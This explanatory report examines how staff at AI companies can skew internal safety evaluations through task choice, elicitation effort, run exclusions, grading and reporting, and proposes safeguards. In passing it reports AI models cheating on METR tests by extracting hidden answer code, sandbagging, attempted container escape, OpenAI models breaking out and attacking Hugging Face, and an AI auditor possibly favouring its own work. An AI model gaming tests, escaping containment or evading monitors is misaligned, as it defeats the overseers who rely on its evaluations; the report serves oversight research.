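# Insider influence on AI companies' internal safety evaluations, and safeguards against it

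## What is an internal safety evaluation, and who decides what it shows?

Companies that develop large AI models test them for danger before release, and increasingly during training. An internal safety evaluation is a test that a company's staff run on a model to judge how dangerous it is or how well its safeguards work. The company uses the results to help decide whether to keep training the model, let its employees use it or offer it to the public.

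Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and how it will act on the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. A good deal of public policy therefore relies on companies' tests of their own products. Company staff are well placed to run these tests because they have access to unreleased models, know how the company trained them and have the computing power to test them at length. But their employer gains or loses by the results, and often only a few staff know a given test well enough to interpret it.

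### What the tests measure

Some tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes an example from biology. Experts wrote tests on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. OpenAI also checks whether the model can use other software, such as to order precursor materials online. A high score does not prove that a novice with the model could build a weapon. The automated tests are proxies, and someone has to judge how well their scores predict success in a real laboratory.

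Other tests check whether a model tends to behave in unwanted ways when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weak points, build an artificial working environment and watch the model in it. OpenAI lists two behaviours that would count against a model: trying to escape from its container and lying to appease a user. These tests are harder to grade than a quiz, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake, and the transcript does not always show which.

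Tests of safeguards measure how well the protections around a model hold. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, programs that detect and block requests about biological weapons, among other things. It also pays outsiders a bounty for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past such protections. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks in-house at least as well as all its bounty hunters together. It built an automated attacker, compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September, and marked the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The bounties gave the company an outside comparison, which many internal tests lack. Even so, Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and planned to judge the result itself, in a report on whether its own findings were "more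 substantial in aggregate", a criterion that is open to interpretation.

### Thresholds, and how hard the testers try

A score has consequences only when a company compares it with a standard, such as a capability threshold. This is the level of a dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the danger from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical when it creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and it needs safeguards even during development.

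Astra was the first model to reach the higher level. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might be that capable. The announcement followed more evidence and further tests.

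Companies define thresholds in words, so deciding whether numerical test results meet them takes judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can be met if the rate of AI progress doubles and it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Two honest people could look at the same data and disagree about whether either threshold had been met. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI leaves less room for disagreement by setting what it calls indicative thresholds, which are scores fixed beforehand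 as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold.

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the most it can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. OpenAI says it aims to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Its testers are to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps).

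The number of attempts testers allow can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task in 10% of single attempts. If testers allow ten independent attempts and count the task as solved when any of them works, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With an indicative threshold of 50%, the model is well below the threshold with one attempt and well above it with ten. Both figures are accurate, but which one is relevant depends on whether a real attacker could try ten times, and usually they could. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

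### One result on its way up through OpenAI

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, every covered model goes through a set of automated tests before release. Staff compile the scores, with any remarks that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. They submit the report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

If the report puts the figure at 10%, the advisory group may conclude that the model is below the High threshold and recommend no further action. If the figure is 65%, the group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red-teamers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Once the group accepts that the model has crossed the threshold, it uses a second document, the Safeguards Report, to decide whether the planned protections reduce the risk enough.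 It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards or call for stronger ones. The numbers do not bind the group at any point, since it is supposed to reach a holistic judgement that also considers how sound the tests were.

That freedom is hard to avoid because the proxies are so rough. The process is weakest when a score is low, because a low score can end the inquiry, whereas a high one leads to more questions. Yet OpenAI itself says a low score shows only the least a model can do.

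The advisory group makes recommendations to what the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. The same person appoints the group's members and chair for limited terms, and may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule is sensible, because otherwise the group could block a release merely by failing to meet, even though nobody had given it a veto. But the rule also leaves the group's influence dependent on the goodwill of the executive it advises.

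The board is the only body in the chain that can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, as OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices*. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the committee to examine each release, and the committee would have to know that there was something to examine.

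The advisory group, the chief executive and the board face the same limit, because they mostly judge a report that other people have written. If the testers made only single attempts, and the report does not mention that they could have made ten, all three can agree on 10% even if everyone acted in good faith. The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, and employees may request a summary of the results, but neither is required.

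### What is in force at OpenAI now

This chain may not last. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A month later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Axios noted that most of the framework dates back to 2023.

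The 2025 text nevertheless appears to be the latest version OpenAI has published. The company applied that text's thresholds to Astra in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It refers to the 2025 appendix for the details of who decides on deployment, and adds one body, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for the purposes of EU rules. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

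The most recent account is OpenAI's blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A model now needs to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. That brings the checks forward, which makes sense when the danger can arise during training. The post is less definite than the 2025 framework about who decides. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, under the oversight of the board's committee, whereas under the framework the group routinely receives the Capabilities Report. The post is only a summary, so this wording may not reflect a change of policy. But until the new framework appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the group still sees every case.

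It is also not entirely clear who does the work at the bottom of the chain. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the team's subjects among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's reply that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts describe work divided by subject, and they differ mainly on whether the result still counts as a team.

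### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has moved further from fixed rules. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold. Since February 2026 the policy has centred on Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. Anthropic publishes these reports with some redactions. For models that can automate research on a large scale, it plans to have at least one disinterested outside party review the report.

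The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides a further check. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. OpenAI's framework contains no such power over the choice of reviewers. The reviewers check the report's argument, but Anthropic's staff still produce the evidence.

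Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a version of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. Under that version, a test result that reached an alert level led to a response plan, which corporate bodies such as the laboratory's AGI Safety Council had to approve. The decision therefore rested with a group within the company instead of one named executive. Google has since revised the framework, so responsibilities may now be divided differently.

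### Three forms of insider influence

In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an evaluation or authority over it, from a test engineer to the chief executive. Insider influence is any effect of insiders' interests, loyalties or pressures on an evaluation's result, whether or not anyone intends it. The term covers only people here, although Anthropic sometimes calls AI systems insiders too, and a model can spoil its own test by deliberately doing badly.

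Someone influences an evaluation when their interests change its result. A chief executive who reads an accurate report and releases the model anyway may be reckless, but he has not influenced the evaluation, because the result is unchanged and the board can compare it with his decision. In practice the distinction is blurred, because whether a model has crossed a threshold is itself partly a judgement by senior people.

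The plainest form of insider influence is deliberate falsification. For example, an engineer might delete the runs in which the model broke into the target system and report the rest as the full set, knowing that the report is false. A tamper-evident log, which shows whether anyone has altered or deleted an entry, would expose him, and a colleague who reran the test might too.

Neither helps much against motivated judgement, in which people believe what suits them. For example, a team that has worked towards a launch for months might try a few prompts, get a low score and feel that it has tried hard enough, whereas it would have looked for a fault in the test if the score had been high. Every entry in the log would still be genuine. It might help to fix the number of attempts and the grading rules before anyone sees a score, and to have someone with no stake in the launch read the results.

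Pressure from superiors is a separate problem because it can affect a tester who has no illusions about the model and no wish to mislead anyone. Suppose she thinks the model needs two more weeks of elicitation, but the manager who decides on her promotion tells her that the report is due on Friday and that "inconclusive" will not do. A second reviewer who answers to the same manager will feel the same pressure, and a superior can override rules fixed in advance. The tester needs a manager who does not gain by the launch, protection against dismissal, and a way to reach the board or someone outside the company. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework, which partly meets these needs if staff trust the channel.

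The forms also overlap. Pressure from above makes a convenient reading of the data more attractive, and someone who has convinced himself that a test is flawed may not feel that he is falsifying anything when he leaves it out.

Insider influence can make a model look safer than it is (a false all-clear) or more dangerous than it is (a false alarm). Most of the worry is about false all-clears, but insiders can also raise false alarms. An engineer who thinks the company is moving too fast might count a model's incomplete hacking attempt as a success. A team whose budget depends on a certain danger has a reason to find it, and a company may welcome a reputation for building powerful models. False alarms can hold back useful work in medicine or cyberdefence, and they make the next warning easier to dismiss.

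An evaluation can overstate danger without anyone having influenced it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. A rule this cautious will sometimes produce false alarms by design. Under OpenAI's procedure, a high score leads to further review, and the people who want to release the model have strong reason to contest it. False alarms therefore tend to get more scrutiny than false all-clears, which nearly everyone who sees them welcomes.

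## How can a small group of staff change the result?

Staff make most of the decisions behind a test score before any manager sees it. They choose the tasks, the version of the model and how much effort goes into the test. They then decide which runs count, how to grade them, how the score compares with the threshold and what to tell the people in charge. These decisions all take judgement, so a few people can change the result, and an honest tester may make the same choice as a dishonest one.

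An invented example shows roughly how large these effects can be. A company tests whether a model can break into computer systems, using 50 tasks and an indicative threshold of 60%. The model solves 32 tasks, or 64%, so it is over the threshold and will face further review.

### The tasks and the model

Before anyone writes a task, the company has to decide which dangers to test for. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. A team then develops or adopts tests to match, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require the group to approve individual tasks. Leaders can also remove a whole subject. In 2025 OpenAI took persuasion out of the framework, saying the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI published both the definition and the reason, so outsiders can at least challenge that decision.

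The mix of easy and hard tasks is much less visible. Suppose the 50 tasks include 20 easy ones, of which the model solves 18, and 30 hard ones, of which it solves 14. With 10 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, the same model would solve about 55% of the tasks at the same rates and fall below the threshold. The team might have a good reason to prefer the harder mix, since a test that every model passes is of little use. The change would look worse if the team made it after seeing early scores. Running an older model on both sets would show how much of the drop came from the tasks, and an outside specialist could judge which set is closer to what a real attacker has to do.

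The model that testers examine may also differ from the one that customers get. Companies often keep training until shortly before launch, while thorough tests can take weeks, so the people in charge of training have to hand over a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through. Under OpenAI's framework, the company selects "an appropriate checkpoint" during development, and the advisory group decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The framework covers a minor update if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. This is somewhat circular, because someone has to test the update to discover the gain.

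When staff give evaluators an early checkpoint, the reason is usually scheduling. But a low score from an unfinished model, or from one that refuses most hacking requests, is poor evidence of what the finished model could do for someone who has bypassed its refusals. If the company records exactly which versions it tested and released, anyone with access to both records can spot a mismatch. Repeating some of the tasks on the released version would show whether the mismatch mattered.

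### How hard the testers try

Weak elicitation is harder to detect, because records don't show what else the testers could have tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example involving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When researchers at Project Naptime gave it a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

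The first testers could have been careful and unbiased and still lacked an idea that someone else had later. GPT-4 Turbo is out of date, but Barnett and Thiergart are still right that, in general, there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out the best a model can do.

The engineer who builds the scaffold often decides when to stop improving it, within a deadline and computing budget that managers set. There is always a respectable reason to stop, but it is less convincing if the team spent three weeks on the previous model and three days on this one, or if the score was still rising with every improvement when work ended just below the threshold. The strongest evidence of too little effort would be a colleague getting a much higher score from the model in an afternoon. Even that would not show that anyone kept the effort small on purpose.

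### Which runs count

Now suppose the testers review the 32 solved tasks, conclude that six are "broken", and drop them. That leaves 26 solved out of 44, or 59%, which puts the model below the threshold. Dropping only five would not be enough, since it would leave 27 out of 45, exactly 60%.

Test engineers usually make these decisions, often without consulting anyone, and they could hardly do their job otherwise. Servers crash, software updates make tasks unusable, and a task that reveals its answer does not measure skill. But it is odd that the model had solved all six faulty tasks. If the faults were unrelated to success, the probability of this would be 32/50 × 31/49 × 30/48 × 29/47 × 28/46 × 27/45, or about 6%. That is a reason to ask questions but far from proof, because some faults, such as a leaked answer, make a task easier and so occur mainly in solved tasks.

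A more useful question is whether the testers inspected the 18 failures as carefully. Suppose they find that four of those tasks were impossible because a necessary file was missing. Dropping those as well leaves 26 out of 40, or 65%, which puts the model back over the threshold. The testers were right about each of the first six tasks, but they were wrong to look for faults only where finding one would lower the score.

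If the team recorded the reason and date for every exclusion, a colleague could see whether the testers already knew the scores at the time and whether they treated successes and failures alike. Setting the exclusion rule in advance would leave less to argue about.

### Grading, and METR's three estimates

Grading can change the score by as much with fewer tasks. If the graders decide that three of the 32 solutions were only partial, the model has solved 29 out of 50, or 58%. Regrading these three tasks lowers the score more than dropping six does, because regraded tasks still count in the total.

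The graders may be the experts who wrote the tasks, hired specialists, or an AI model that follows written instructions. They will meet cases that nobody foresaw, such as a model that gets into the target system but crashes it on the way, or one that describes a laboratory procedure correctly except for one step. Reasonable people will grade these differently. A second grader who has not seen the first grades can show how much the result depends on who does the grading. Mixing in some unlabelled answers from an older model would also help. If the team is stricter about what counts as success for the new model than for the old one, it needs to explain why.

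A test by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how much one grading rule can matter. In June, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, in one task Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR had to decide how to treat such runs, and calculated the result in three ways.

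| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although METR used the same model and the same runs and was not trying to mislead anyone. Each rule has some justification. Counting the runs as failures makes sense if the question is whether Sol can do the work as set. But a criminal would not care whether the model had followed the rules, and in a hacking test the ability to get at hidden source code may be exactly what the testers want to measure. Leaving the runs out treats them as neither successes nor failures, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative,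 which is why the interval is so wide.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also thought that the prompts and the wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats, so earlier choices about the test can determine how much the grading rule matters. METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

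METR published all three estimates. A team that reported only the 11.3-hour estimate would also have followed an established method, but its readers would not have known how fragile the figure was.

### Comparing the score with the threshold

Even if everyone accepts the original 32 out of 50, the result is uncertain because 50 tasks are a small sample. The standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 50), or about 0.068. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 77%, with the 60% threshold well inside it.

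With 50 tasks, the interval includes the 60% threshold for any result from 24 to 36 solved tasks, so the evidence neither shows that the model has crossed the threshold nor rules it out. The decision can then depend on whether the committee wants proof of danger before it acts or proof of safety. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of what an attacker might try. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks do not come from standardised test sets.

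Senior people usually make this decision, as the advisory group does at OpenAI. They may have sound reasons to discount a score of 64%, for instance if specialists have told them that the tasks are much easier than real attacks. One could check whether they are consistent by looking at how they handled earlier models with similar scores. If they order more tests after 64% but never after 58%, their standard of proof depends on the result.

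The choice of evidence matters even more when a threshold has no number attached. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report drew on a survey in its discussion of automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys, meaning answers whose confidence matches how often they are right. It also says the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Whoever picks a survey's respondents and words its questions can have a large effect on the answers without changing the model.

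### What the decision-makers read

Finally, someone has to write the report, and at OpenAI the staff who do so must decide which observations are "noteworthy" enough to include alongside the scores. They have to be selective, because no executive can read thousands of transcripts and a report that included everything would be useless. But a sentence such as "The model solved 59% of tasks after the removal of six faulty ones" can be true and still leave out the original score of 64%. A reader could not work out that score without knowing how many tasks there were and how many of the six the model had solved. The reader also would not know that the testers had looked for faults only among the tasks the model had solved.

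To find such an omission, a reviewer would have to compare the report with a full list of runs and exclusions. It might be quicker to ask the people who ran the test, separately from their manager, what they would have added.

### What happens when many people analyse the same data

Research in other fields gives some idea of how much honest people's choices can change a result. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. All the teams used the same data, which covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Each team chose its own method. The teams then commented on one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own.

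The organisers compared the teams' results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with dark skin, and the estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors they took into account, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, nor the marks that other analysts gave their work readily explained the differences in results.

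The estimates were mostly closer together than the full range suggests. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The conventional cut-off for statistical significance split the teams 20 to nine. A capability threshold can split safety test results in the same way. When the true figure is close to the threshold, modest differences in method can lead to opposite verdicts.

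Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the project and questioned the pessimistic conclusion that many readers had drawn from it. One possible objection is that the teams may have been estimating slightly different things. Safety testers have fewer statistical choices than the football analysts had, but elicitation also lets them influence the data, which the analysts could not do.

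Two experiments with AI agents in place of human analysts suggest what happens when the analyst prefers one answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a dataset, a question and a short paragraph stating a belief. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously but did not say which result to report. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, looking at earlier results before choosing what to try next, and then selected one model to report.

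Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The gap between the agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

The two sides got almost the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as they continued. In one instance, two agents got nearly identical negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated its estimate as evidence, while the other suspected a flaw in the comparison and adjusted for it. The testers who searched only the solved tasks for faults were similarly selective about which results they questioned.

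Reviewers had little chance of noticing, because they could not see the other 99 models the agent had chosen from. They had only a summary about as detailed as a typical published paper. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports. Miao and colleagues also had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics review each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). The reviewers were probably right that most of the analyses were sound.

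In the second experiment, belief alone mattered less. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets, including the football data, and fixed in advance the quantity the AI agents had to estimate. Results still varied widely. Even among runs that passed an audit, the share supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents primed to doubt it and agents told to search for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

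The evidence on belief is therefore mixed for both people and agents. One possible explanation is that Miao's agents had more opportunity to search, since they could look at 100 results and keep one. If so, a safety tester who watches the score while deciding what to try next risks skewing the result, even if she is honest.

Miao and colleagues propose a way to measure how unusual a reported result is. They collect many defensible analyses of the same data, then find the share with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low. The m-value is twice the smaller share. A small m-value means that few reasonable analysts would have reported such an extreme result. For the immigration question, the full set of analyses cost about $100 to produce. Of the results that human researchers had reported, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of that set.

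When people disagree about a test, a company could use the same idea and recalculate the score under every reasonable rule for exclusions and grading. If most of the rules gave scores between 62% and 66%, a reported 59% would need a good explanation. The method would not help with weak elicitation, because it can only rescore runs that took place.

### When only one person can do the work

Such checks require a second person who is able to do them. Key-person dependence means that a result depends on one person, or a few, whose work nobody else can check. It could easily arise in at least three jobs.

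Weapons experts are the most obvious example of a small group that could change the result. OpenAI relies on domain experts to write its biology tests, and few people know both how a dangerous pathogen behaves in the laboratory and how to judge a model's advice about it. OpenAI also restricts access to systems and data to people who need it for their work, and it can limit what it tells employees about test results when the information is highly sensitive. These precautions are sensible, but they reduce the number of people who could notice a mistake. Nuclear risks are even harder to evaluate because much of the knowledge is classified, and OpenAI accepts that it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. If the only expert involved says that a model's instructions would fail at the fourth step, a committee of AI executives is unlikely to challenge that judgment.

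The engineer who owns the test software can also influence the result. This engineer knows how long the program waits before it stops a task, how often it retries after a crash and what it records when something goes wrong. Colleagues may use the program every day without reading the code. Suppose the program cut off four of the 18 failed tasks in the example after 30 minutes, and the model would have solved them in 40. With a longer limit, the score would have been 36 out of 50, or 72%. The engineer may have set the limit two years earlier, for a slower model and a smaller budget, and then forgotten about it. A colleague could find the problem by running the same tasks on software that someone else had written.

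Elicitation depends on skill that is difficult to write down. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% came from a better approach to the same problem, and some people are much better than others at finding such approaches. If the company's best specialist is busy with another launch, the next model may get a lower score because someone less skilled tested it. That could produce a false all-clear that nobody intended. When the specialist reports that there is nothing more to get out of a model, her manager has no good way to tell whether she is right or has stopped because she is tired or anxious to please.

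An expert whom the company cannot replace is in a stronger position to refuse to sign a report she disagrees with. But it is easier to put pressure on one person than on five, and if she resigns in protest, the company may lose its ability to run the test properly. The company could check how much it depends on her by asking a colleague to reproduce last month's result from the written instructions while she is on holiday.

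### AI agents as testers and graders

AI agents could make companies less dependent on scarce staff. Each of Miao's agents completed its analysis in about 15 minutes, for about $1.68. A company that used to need several engineers to run and grade a test could soon do it with one engineer and many agents.

That would also extend the influence of the one engineer who remained. Suppose ten people each grade a tenth of the transcripts, and one of them is too lenient. His leniency affects a tenth of the grades, and the others may notice that his results look different. If one person writes the instructions for an AI grader, a lenient phrase can affect every grade. There will be no differences between graders to reveal the leniency, and no colleagues reading transcripts who might mention a strange one.

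Anthropic has used AI grading on a large scale to measure its own research. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, and had its own models make the ratings. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

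The index bears on one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, which concerns how far AI is speeding up AI progress, though it is not strictly a safety evaluation. The result depends heavily on the boundary between AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and AL4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A slight change in how the rating instructions describe "close" direction could move many records from one level to the other. It is unclear whether Anthropic would prefer a high or a low figure, since a high one is good publicity for Claude but a low one keeps the company further from its threshold.

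Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work, and the lack of standard methods. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models that produced the analyses. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's own runs, the lowest share for any of the four. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have favoured work that resembled its own, and we cannot tell which from the rejection rates alone. Anthropic could test its ratings by asking people, and a model from another company, to rate a random sample of the same records.

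The company's system for monitoring its agents shows how little of such work people may read. Mint reports that one part of it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to staff, or about one in 2,000. This may be a good use of staff time, but whoever decides how the system ranks the transcripts also decides, in effect, which ones everyone else will know about.

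On the other hand, agents can keep much better records than people. Miao's agents logged every model they fitted, including the ones they discarded, which human researchers rarely do. Bertran's auditor had the complete transcripts and rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to look for support, compared with between 21% and 23% of the rest. Many of the runs with that instruction still passed. But an AI grader may leave less room for influence than ten people who never wrote down their reasons, if a colleague can read its instructions, change a doubtful phrase and grade everything again overnight.

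## What has happened at AI companies so far?

None of the best-known cases at AI companies proves that staff falsified a test for dangerous capabilities. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because outsiders could rarely detect the methods described above. Most of the public evidence is of pressure, such as launch dates that left little time for testing and warnings that executives set aside. Most of it also concerns OpenAI, but this may be because its current and former staff talk to journalists more. The shortage of similar stories about other companies therefore does not show that those companies test more honestly.

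### Testing against a launch date

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and then compressed the tests into one week.

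OpenAI denied cutting corners, although it conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach. Both sides therefore agree that the schedule was tight, but not on whether the testers needed more time.

The case is good evidence that superiors applied pressure, but only weak evidence that the result was wrong. OpenAI later published its risk ratings for GPT-4o, which were low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. Nobody appears to have shown that these ratings were mistaken. But a week leaves testers little time for elicitation, so any error probably made the model look safer than it was.

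The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the problem had become worse. Testers had months to examine GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, but sometimes only days for newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That answer is fair for running and grading tasks, but less convincing for abilities that testers find only by working with a model for a long time.

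Staff may also have felt unable to speak about this. In August 2024 a US senator wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about non-disclosure agreements that allegedly stopped employees from reporting safety concerns to regulators. The letter cited the Post's reporting on GPT-4o, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

A more serious complaint about haste emerged in September 2026. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They worried that OpenAI could not gauge how advanced the models were or keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

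The New York Times saw messages from the exchange and described them in an article republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The warnings are therefore well documented, but the claim that OpenAI added no protections in response comes only from the employees, whom the newspaper did not name. A company spokesman said OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

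OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In effect, OpenAI admitted that it had thought a model safer than it was, and that the mistake had consequences outside the company.

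This does not show that anyone had influenced an evaluation. The underestimate could have come from a low test score, too little elicitation or an untested assumption. It is also unclear whether the two employees were worried about the same model. Still, Pachocki's account fits theirs quite well. Executives who sincerely believed their models were not very dangerous would have seen little risk in hurrying, and hurrying would have made it harder to find out that they were wrong.

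Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, wrote to OpenAI over the summer, and the company's reply on 31 August left the warnings out of its account of the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained about the omission in a second letter on 29 October. The omission may have been innocent, since whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the emails.

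On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If that result holds up, what the two employees were asking for could have made a large difference. However, OpenAI ran the replay itself, and knowing that an attack took place makes it easier to catch.

### Llama 4 and Grok

Two cases from 2025 come closer to manipulation, though neither involved a test for dangerous capabilities. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that the public could download. The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

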